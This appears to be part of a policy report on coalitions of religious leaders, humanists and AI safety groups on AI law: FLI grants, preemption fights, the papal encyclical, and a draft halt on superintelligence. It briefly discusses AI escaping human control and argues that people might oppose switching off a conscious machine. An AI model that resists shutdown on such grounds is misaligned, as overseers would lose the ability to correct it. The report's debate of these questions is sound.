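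Sixteen projects won funding. Islamic scholars in the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration on AI, and a group in India will seek a consensus among Hindus. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, will cover AI in its podcast and in training for ministers. A Reform Jewish project will educate rabbis, and a Catholic media organisation will hold an event in Washington. Another grant supports a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries, a description that fits the World Council of Churches. The network will set red lines and try to influence global rules on AI. If its governing body votes on the red lines, this grant could produce a position with a mandate, which the American letters mostly lacked.

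FLI also paid for teaching materials. In Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025), two nonprofits announced courses for evangelical churches in Southern California and for mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. They also promised a guide to public consultations so that congregations could act on what they learned. The Christian and Muslim courses were online by November 2026 at AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*. Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* lists a representative of the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group, as a member.

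The Alliance for Secure AI has been recruiting clergy directly. Its *Virtual Convening* shows 59 people registered for its first online meeting of religious leaders. The Alliance offers pastors a handbook with sermon ideas and an eight-week course for small groups. It assures them on a draft recruitment page, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, that membership requires "Nothing beyond what you choose" and that they can keep their support private. These terms will attract cautious pastors. But the evangelical climate campaign of 2006 also had many signatories who had no further obligations to it, and few defended it when opponents attacked.

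ARI's contribution has been mostly political. Its staff published the faith leaders' letters on preemption and weapons, sent them to the press and kept a public list of people opposed to preemption.

### The charge that the alliance is manufactured

David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's chief adviser on AI, said in November 2025 that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against the technology. Fortune (2025) says he meant funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long paid for research on AI risk. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile and partisan article, accused the same movement of creating a fake grassroots organisation, Humans First, to win over the right. Neither accusation was mainly about churches, but a critic could extend it to them.

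The critic would have some good evidence. FLI distributed the letter to Trump, hosts it online and later gave it to grant applicants as an example. A few people, especially Moore and Kim, appear repeatedly. Toscano and Zachary Davis, who directs Faith Matters, both signed the November 2025 letter. FLI funded both of their organisations, but neither the letter nor ARI's press release mentioned the grants. The press release also cited a poll by the Institute for Family Studies without mentioning that FLI supported the institute. FLI's pages giving the amounts are dated July 2026, eight months after the letter. FLI also advertised its religious grants on a website for effective altruists, in its *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects*.

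Some conservatives were already suspicious of this kind of funding. *When Progressive Foundations Fund Evangelism*, in First Things, had accused the American Values Coalition, where Nazworth works, of trying to move evangelicals to the left with progressive money. Evangelicals had heard a similar complaint in 2006, when the Hewlett Foundation paid for their leaders' climate campaign.

The case that this is ordinary organising is stronger. Advocacy groups routinely look for partners, pay for their projects and help them reach reporters. Religious concern about AI is also older than these grants. The Vatican launched its Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, Southern Baptists passed a resolution on AI in 2023, and the US Catholic bishops sent Congress recommendations in June 2025. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reports that the bishops have since formed a task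 force to deal with legislators and technology companies. FLI expected to choose the winners of its religious grants in May 2026, so those grants cannot have paid for the 2025 letters.

Besides FLI, the University of Notre Dame has also funded work on faith and AI. It has given more than $800,000 to 12 organisations, out of more than 160 that applied, according to Heinzekehr, in *Institute for Ethics and the Common Good awards faith and AI rapid*. The AI industry is also making religious appeals. Mother Jones (2026) describes Christians in technology who present innovation as a moral duty, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI companies have held their own meetings with clergy.

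The religious partners have not simply repeated FLI's views, which is the best evidence of their independence. The evangelicals told Trump to win the AI race, which FLI wants to stop. The November 2025 signatories left out superintelligence, FLI's main concern. The Rome statement is weaker evidence of independence because its paragraph on superintelligence follows FLI's so closely.

FLI's money probably made existing religious opposition to AI companies louder and better organised. The organisers of the November letter still made a mistake by not mentioning the grants. They could easily have added a line saying which signatories' organisations had received money from AI safety groups, and Sacks would then have had nothing to expose.

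### The missing humanists

Organised humanists have hardly taken part. No humanist association signed the letters of November 2025 or September 2026, and none appears among the organisations displayed on the declaration's website. The actor Stephen Fry, a patron of Humanists UK, signed the superintelligence statement, but as an individual. Humanists International did, however, adopt its own declaration on AI at its general assembly in Luxembourg in July 2025.

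The secular partners in this alliance are AI safety groups, unions and consumer organisations, not worldview communities such as humanist associations. Evangelicals, Jews, Latter-day Saints and Buddhists came together on the texts, so worldview communities did cooperate, but this does not show whether a church and a humanist association can campaign together on AI.

Humanists would have found some of the texts hard to sign. The Rome signatories based human dignity on the belief that people are made in the image of a Creator, and the signatories of the November letter wrote "as faith leaders". FLI's invitation to religious applicants might also have put humanists off, because it warned of power in the hands of an "unrepresentative secular elite". The phrase was aimed at technology executives, but an atheist could easily take it personally.

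Religious language cannot fully explain the humanists' absence, because the September 2026 letter to the Senate contains no theology. Perhaps nobody asked them, or they had too few staff to take on another issue. They could still write to Congress separately in support of the same provision, which would show legislators that support is broad without requiring anyone to sign a statement of religious belief.

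### Three demands and their results

Most of the allies' work concerns three of their many demands. The last column uses the four-level scale of success, where 1 is a joint statement and 2 is a joint campaign.

| Demand | Who supports it | Result by December 2026 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep state AI laws | Faith leaders, AI safety and child-safety groups, unions, consumer groups, state officials of both parties | Congress dropped preemption twice in 2025 and has not passed it since | 2 |
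| Protect children from chatbots | Faith leaders, family and child-safety groups, with AI safety groups in support | Toscano's network helped shape a Senate bill | 2 |
| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | AI scientists, FLI and some religious leaders, mostly as individuals | No such prohibition is law | 1 |

The first row could arguably be rated higher, because several state AI laws have stayed in force despite serious attempts to override them, which meets the criterion for level 4. But state legislators passed those laws, and the allies only helped defend them.

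Child protection is the cause most likely to produce a law that the allies can take credit for. Chow reported that a working group from Toscano's network shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions, chatbots that imitate friends or romantic partners. The NAE joined another coalition that asked the House to restrict chatbots. Pastors see the problem in their own congregations and can object to it without a theory of superintelligence. In September 2026, however, ARI and its partners still listed chatbot safety for children among the measures that deserved Congress's attention.

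Support for the third demand may be growing. In *Experts*, Christian (2026) quoted two Catholic specialists who thought calls to slow AI development were worth heeding. But nobody has organised churches behind a particular limit, and the October 2025 signatories have not agreed on who would decide whether superintelligence was safe.

The demand that matters most to many AI safety groups has therefore made the least progress, while the most successful one leaves the content of the law to the states. Leicht points out in *The Flood* that this could divide AI safety groups from their allies if Congress offered strict federal rules against catastrophic AI risks in return for preempting state laws. Some AI safety groups might want to accept, but most of their allies against preemption, including child-safety groups and unions, would refuse, because they would lose the state laws they care about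 and gain protection from a danger that worries them less. AI safety groups would then have to risk losing either those allies or their best chance of a federal safety law.

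## Handling disagreements within a coalition on AI

Subjects other than preemption could also divide the allies. Religious bodies, organised humanists and AI safety groups have each published what they want from AI, and they differ about why people matter, which dangers are most urgent and whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Some of these differences would block a joint proposal, but others matter only if someone insists on including them.

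### Three texts on the same questions

Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on 25 May 2026. He works within Catholic social teaching, which holds that every person has God-given dignity. In a passage quoted in The Verge Today's *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions* (2026), he accepts that AI systems may "often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity". But he thinks they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. His main concerns, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI amid increased*, include work, human relationships, war and the power of a handful of companies. He does not discuss superintelligence.

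The general assembly of Humanists International voted on 6 July 2025 to adopt its own declaration, the *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025), which gives the text a mandate. Humanists UK wrote the draft with advice from AI experts and other member organisations, according to its *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025). The declaration appeals to values "rooted in reason, evidence, and our shared humanity". The first of its ten principles is that AI must never displace human judgment. The next concerns the concentration of wealth and power in too few hands. The ninth covers "long-term risks to human survival" alongside environmental harm.

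The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, is much shorter. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Its preface lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" as the first concern and extinction as the last.

| | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Luxembourg Declaration | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes humans valuable | A dignity that comes from God | Dignity, reason and shared humanity | No answer, though dignity is among the things people could lose |
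| Harms that come first | Damage to work, relationships and peace; concentrated power | Loss of human judgment; concentrated power | Loss of economic usefulness and control, up to extinction |
| Superintelligence | No discussion | No mention by name | The whole subject |
| What governments should do | Regulate firmly, slow development, keep lethal decisions with people | Keep AI under democratic control, protect rights, commit to safety research | Prohibit it until two conditions are met |

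The three are closer than the third row suggests, because a topic's absence from a text is weak evidence of what its author thinks. When a reporter asked Leo about catastrophic risks from AI in September 2026, he replied that experts' concerns about AI going rogue were not "fake news" (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*). The humanists have welcomed Leo's concerns about AI, but Humanists UK's *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* (2026) also points out that the humanist movement had published its own framework a year earlier. Each side will probably want to keep its own text, so a coalition would do better to agree on a provision than to negotiate a fourth declaration.

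### Whether an AI system could have experience

Pope Leo told a Vatican meeting on 30 October 2026 that machines are tools, not persons, and should have no legal status, according to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). An atheist can make a good case for the same conclusion. Companies train chatbots on human writing, so a chatbot could talk fluently about its feelings whether or not it had any. It also lacks a body to keep alive and an evolutionary history of pain, which are among our reasons for thinking that animals suffer. And if the law treated the machine as a person, a company might blame it for harm the company caused.

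The argument that a machine could matter morally starts from how little anyone knows about how brains produce experience. If experience depends on how a brain processes information, a machine organised in the right way might have it too. The delegates in Luxembourg wrote that people have responsibilities to "other animals", so they already accept that a being can matter without being human. A humanist who thinks moral status depends on the ability to suffer would have no principled reason to ignore a machine that could suffer. Anthropic considers the moral status of its Claude models deeply uncertain.

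Other religious traditions do not all agree with Leo. Buddhists generally deny that people have a permanent soul, so for them a machine's lack of one does not distinguish it from a person. In conversations with scientists in 1987, the Dalai Lama would not rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer. Jewish scholars have an older precedent in the golem, an artificial man. About three centuries ago, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided that it could not, noting that a rabbi in the Talmud had returned such a creature to dust, which would have been wrong if it were murder.

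A coalition divided over whether machines can be conscious cannot jointly support laws that would give AI systems rights, or any text declaring that no machine can ever be conscious. The disagreement does not prevent it from supporting safety tests, limits on chatbots for children and rules on weapons. Even a clause denying AI systems legal personhood could win broad support if its sponsors justified it by the need to hold companies liable. Legal standing already does not depend on the capacity for experience, since a company can sue and a dog cannot.

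Concern for machines can also lead people to support a halt. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because conscious machines might suffer in vast numbers. He and Leo could both oppose building such a machine. Once it existed, they might disagree about switching it off, because someone could think it had a claim to go on existing. In the embryo debate, people who assigned embryos a higher moral status consistently wanted tighter restrictions on scientists. People who assign machines a higher moral status may want tighter limits on creating them but weaker human control over them afterwards.

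### Whether people should try to surpass humanity

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and some hope that people will merge with machines. Leo opposes transhumanism in the encyclical, with some qualifications. Organised humanists have a more awkward history with it, because Julian Huxley, who presided over their founding congress, popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. The Luxembourg delegates took no position on enhancement, but they wanted people to be "ambitious in using AI to maximise human freedom", an aim that transhumanists could support.

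Supporters of enhancement point out that medicine already changes what bodies can do. Vaccines give people immunity they would otherwise lack, and few patients refuse a pacemaker because it is artificial. If restoring an 80-year-old's memory is good, it is hard to explain why improving a healthy person's memory must be wrong.

Critics reply that anyone who wants to improve on humanity needs a standard for a better human, and disabled people have often suffered from such standards. Some of what people value most, such as caring for an ageing parent, exists because bodies fail. Unlike someone who takes a drug to live longer, a company that builds machines to replace humanity makes a choice for everybody without their consent.

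Belief in God does not predict which side people take on human enhancement. Latter-day Saints teach that people can become like God, and some founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. Many Jewish thinkers describe people as God's partners in completing creation. Muslim jurists commonly accept treatment that restores the body but are warier of altering what God made when there is no medical need. A Buddhist may share the transhumanist's wish to reduce suffering but still regard the craving for endless life as one of its causes.

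A coalition that includes both sides cannot agree on public money for enhancement or a ban on brain implants for healthy people. It can still work on child protection, autonomous weapons and state AI laws. The dispute also extends to how long a halt on superintelligence should last. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. People with his outlook may want to delay superintelligence until it can be made safe, but would not agree to give it up forever.

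### Whether extinction risk distracts from other harms

Some people worried about superintelligence had hoped for more from the encyclical. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom criticises Leo's attachment to wage labour but would readily forgive it for the sake of an alliance. He considers the encyclical's silence on existential risk a worse flaw. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* makes a similar complaint and notes that an earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), had discussed catastrophic risk.

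People who think extinction risk is a distraction can point out that AI is already harming people. A worker who has lost a job to software needs help this year, while experts still disagree about whether AI could escape human control. Legislators have time for only a few bills. When a company warns that its product may one day overpower humanity, it is also advertising the product's power.

Those who put extinction first reply that nobody could repair the damage afterward. Few people would board an aircraft with a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and work and relationships also depend on people staying alive and in control. There is some evidence that concern about extinction does not reduce the public's concern about present harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about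 existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not measure how legislators divide their time, where the two concerns seem more likely to compete.

Religious traditions can support both priorities. In Jewish law, saving a life overrides almost every other commandment, even when the danger is uncertain, so a rabbi could have good reason to put preventing extinction first. Confucians hold that people become fully human through their roles as children, parents and friends, so a Confucian could regard chatbots that replace those relationships as a grave harm even if nobody died.

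Allies who disagree about which dangers of AI matter most can still agree on independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. An auditor can check both whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon and whether it encourages a lonely teenager to self-harm. These allies will not accept a preamble that ranks the dangers, or a deal that trades protection from one for protection from another.

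Anyone who quotes Leo on this subject should say when and where he was speaking. His September remarks carry weight, but he made them to reporters on a plane and added that he was not in "panic mode". Opponents could easily correct an organiser who attributed them to the encyclical.

### Whether America has to win

The evangelicals who wrote to President Trump in 2025 wanted the United States to win the AI race, and Trump has often warned that it must stay ahead of China. The best argument for winning the race is that the first country with far more capable AI might gain a military advantage that no rival could overcome. American evangelicals also have reason to fear a Chinese victory because China's government has closed unregistered churches and detained Uyghur Muslims in large numbers. If American companies stopped developing more capable AI and Chinese companies did not, the same technology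 might arrive a little later under the control of a worse government.

Opponents of the race answer that each side will cut short its safety tests to stay ahead. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country builds it first. Leo also leads a church with members in both the United States and China. When the reporter asked what the two countries should do, he said political leaders, AI companies and civil society should meet. A Muslim council in Indonesia or a Buddhist one in Thailand would have little reason to endorse an American victory either. The Luxembourg delegates rejected unaccountable power for any "corporation, nation, or special interest".

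Some of this disagreement is about what "winning" means. A person could want America to lead in medical AI and computer chips while hoping that no country builds superintelligence. Johnnie Moore signed both the letter to Trump and FLI's call for a prohibition, which is consistent if he holds this view.

The dispute rules out a halt that applies only to American companies, and probably any global statement that names a preferred winner. It does not affect rules on fake sexual images or chatbots for children, because those rules would hardly slow the most advanced research. Both sides could also accept a halt that China joined, if inspectors could check that China was complying. Checking would be difficult. Large data centres are hard to hide, but better methods could let a developer do the same work with fewer chips.

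### AI companies' meetings with clergy

Pope Leo launched his encyclical himself, which popes do not usually do, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the event. Anthropic had already consulted clergy. It has held meetings with religious leaders, and when it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing how the model should behave, it thanked two Catholic clergymen among its outside readers. Other technology companies had been talking to the Church for years through meetings called the Minerva Dialogues. Microsoft and IBM signed the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020.

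Olah acknowledged that AI companies face commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with society's long-term interests, according to AI Spectrum India's *Pope Leo XIV issues AI encyclical as Anthropic calls for broader ethical*. He therefore wanted oversight from outsiders, including religious institutions. Companies also have a practical reason for contact with religious institutions. People ask chatbots about grief and guilt, and clergy have long experience of answering such questions.

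Religious leaders can also learn from these conversations. Mares reports in *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’ for* that Leo heard "very troubling voices" in the industry warn of weapons beyond effective human control. Leo said this helped convince him that AI "needs to be disarmed".

Critics think the companies get more from the arrangement than the Church does. The Verge Today suggests that a connection with the Vatican could raise Anthropic's standing after its dispute with the Pentagon and help it shape the Church's future recommendations. The Church gains no comparable power over the company. Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* points out that the Vatican cannot write safety standards or force a company to disclose how its systems work. Transformer implied that Leo's encyclical was a comfortable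 one for the head of an AI company to receive.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic weakened the encyclical. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned publicly about AI taking over the internet, so Leo's silence on superintelligence does not seem to be the company's doing. Leo is also harder to influence than most clergy. A commentator told Fortune (2026) that the pope "cannot be bought off" and that Silicon Valley is not used to such an opponent. A local pastor or a small religious charity might find it harder to criticise a company that had paid for them to visit its offices.

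Olah's own argument supports the critics' main point. If commercial pressure distorts a company's decisions, it will also affect which advice the company follows, so a meeting that produces only advice doesn't solve the problem. In October, Leo called for "independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", which a company can't provide by inviting outsiders to meetings.

Clergy can still ask for better terms before they accept an AI company's invitation. The company could agree either to accept its religious advisers' recommendations or to publish its reasons for refusing, as the health secretary had to do with the National Commission's recommendations. It could let the advisers publish their advice and criticise the company afterwards. It could also invite humanists, Muslims and Buddhists, so that it could not choose the tradition whose answers it liked best. A company that refuses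 all of these terms probably wants endorsement more than advice.

AI safety groups should accept similar terms. FLI co-sponsored the October meeting at the Vatican, and it too gains standing from being there.

### A worked example: halting superintelligence

Suppose a coalition wanted to turn FLI's statement into law. The law's central clause would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (the wording Hardin gives) and "strong public buy-in".

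Neither the Holy See nor Humanists International has officially endorsed such a law. The positions below are inferences from each group's publications or its members' statements.

| Party | What it would probably accept | Wording that would drive it away |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | A halt on systems that nobody can control, with independent oversight | Praise for superintelligence as humanity's goal, or a clause on machine rights |
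| Organised humanists | A halt that depends on evidence and a democratic decision | A preamble about God's image, or a ban that no evidence could end |
| AI safety groups | A halt with a high standard of proof | Permission for developers to certify their own systems |
| Evangelicals who want America to win | A halt that also binds China, with inspections | A halt for American companies alone |
| Transhumanists | A temporary halt that spares medical AI | The word "permanent", or a condemnation of enhancement |

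The Catholic row of the table rests partly on a message Leo posted on 30 October. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he wrote that people must "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" uses of AI. He also preferred a reliable system to a more powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". This is close to FLI's first condition, though he was writing before talks on autonomous weapons and did not mention superintelligence.

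The entries in the middle column are compatible, so these five parties could probably agree on a temporary international halt with inspections, an exemption for medical tools and a preamble without theology. The sides in the cloning debate had no such compromise available, because the narrower ban left research cloning legal. A temporary halt on superintelligence would make building it illegal for as long as the halt lasted, so someone who wanted a permanent ban would lose little by accepting the halt.

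AI companies are missing from the table, but they could still persuade governments to reject the law. Winfield reports that several, including Anthropic, have called for slower development so that safety measures can catch up. A prohibition would restrict them much more than a slowdown would.

The drafters would also have to define what they were banning. A regulator cannot easily tell whether an unfinished system will outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, offer different wording in their *Humanity Threshold Declaration*. They say no organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, unless people can monitor the process and halt it.

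An inspector could look for that process before anyone knew how capable its product would be. But a company might avoid the rule by having one employee approve each step, since the process would no longer be fully automated. The Elders' clause also lets work begin once there are ways to monitor and stop it, whether or not the public agrees. An AI safety group might accept the clause as a first step, but humanists who care about democratic control would probably want to restore the requirement for public agreement.

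Suppose in 2035 the American government announces that both of FLI's conditions have been met. In a survey, 70 per cent of AI researchers think superintelligence would be safe, and 55 per cent of American adults want it built. FLI's statement sets no thresholds, so the government can call these results a broad consensus and strong support. A safety group could reply that 30 per cent of the experts still expect danger. Critics would ask how many of the researchers worked for AI companies, and why Americans should decide for people in India or Brazil.

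Better drafting could settle some of these disagreements. The law could name the body that judges the evidence, bar people with a financial interest from it, and require it to publish dissenting opinions. It could also specify how much public support is needed and which countries have to agree.

Even with perfect drafting, the allies would want different things once AI was proven safe. Judging by their comments on FLI's statement, Stuart Russell might be satisfied, but Moore probably would not be. A Catholic might still ask what would become of work once machines did all of it better. Humanists would probably disagree among themselves about the benefits. People who accepted Britain's 14-day rule for different reasons are now dividing in much the same way.

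The partners should therefore decide at the start how the halt would end. If it lapses when an expert body reports that the conditions are met, opponents of superintelligence would have to get a new law passed to keep it. If it continues until legislatures vote to lift it, supporters of superintelligence would have to win that vote. The second version is safer for anyone who wants a permanent ban, and transhumanists might accept it if the law guaranteed a vote by a fixed date. The partners could also publish a sentence with the proposal saying that support for the halt commits nobody to support ending it. Russell and Moore could then back the same law without misleading each other.
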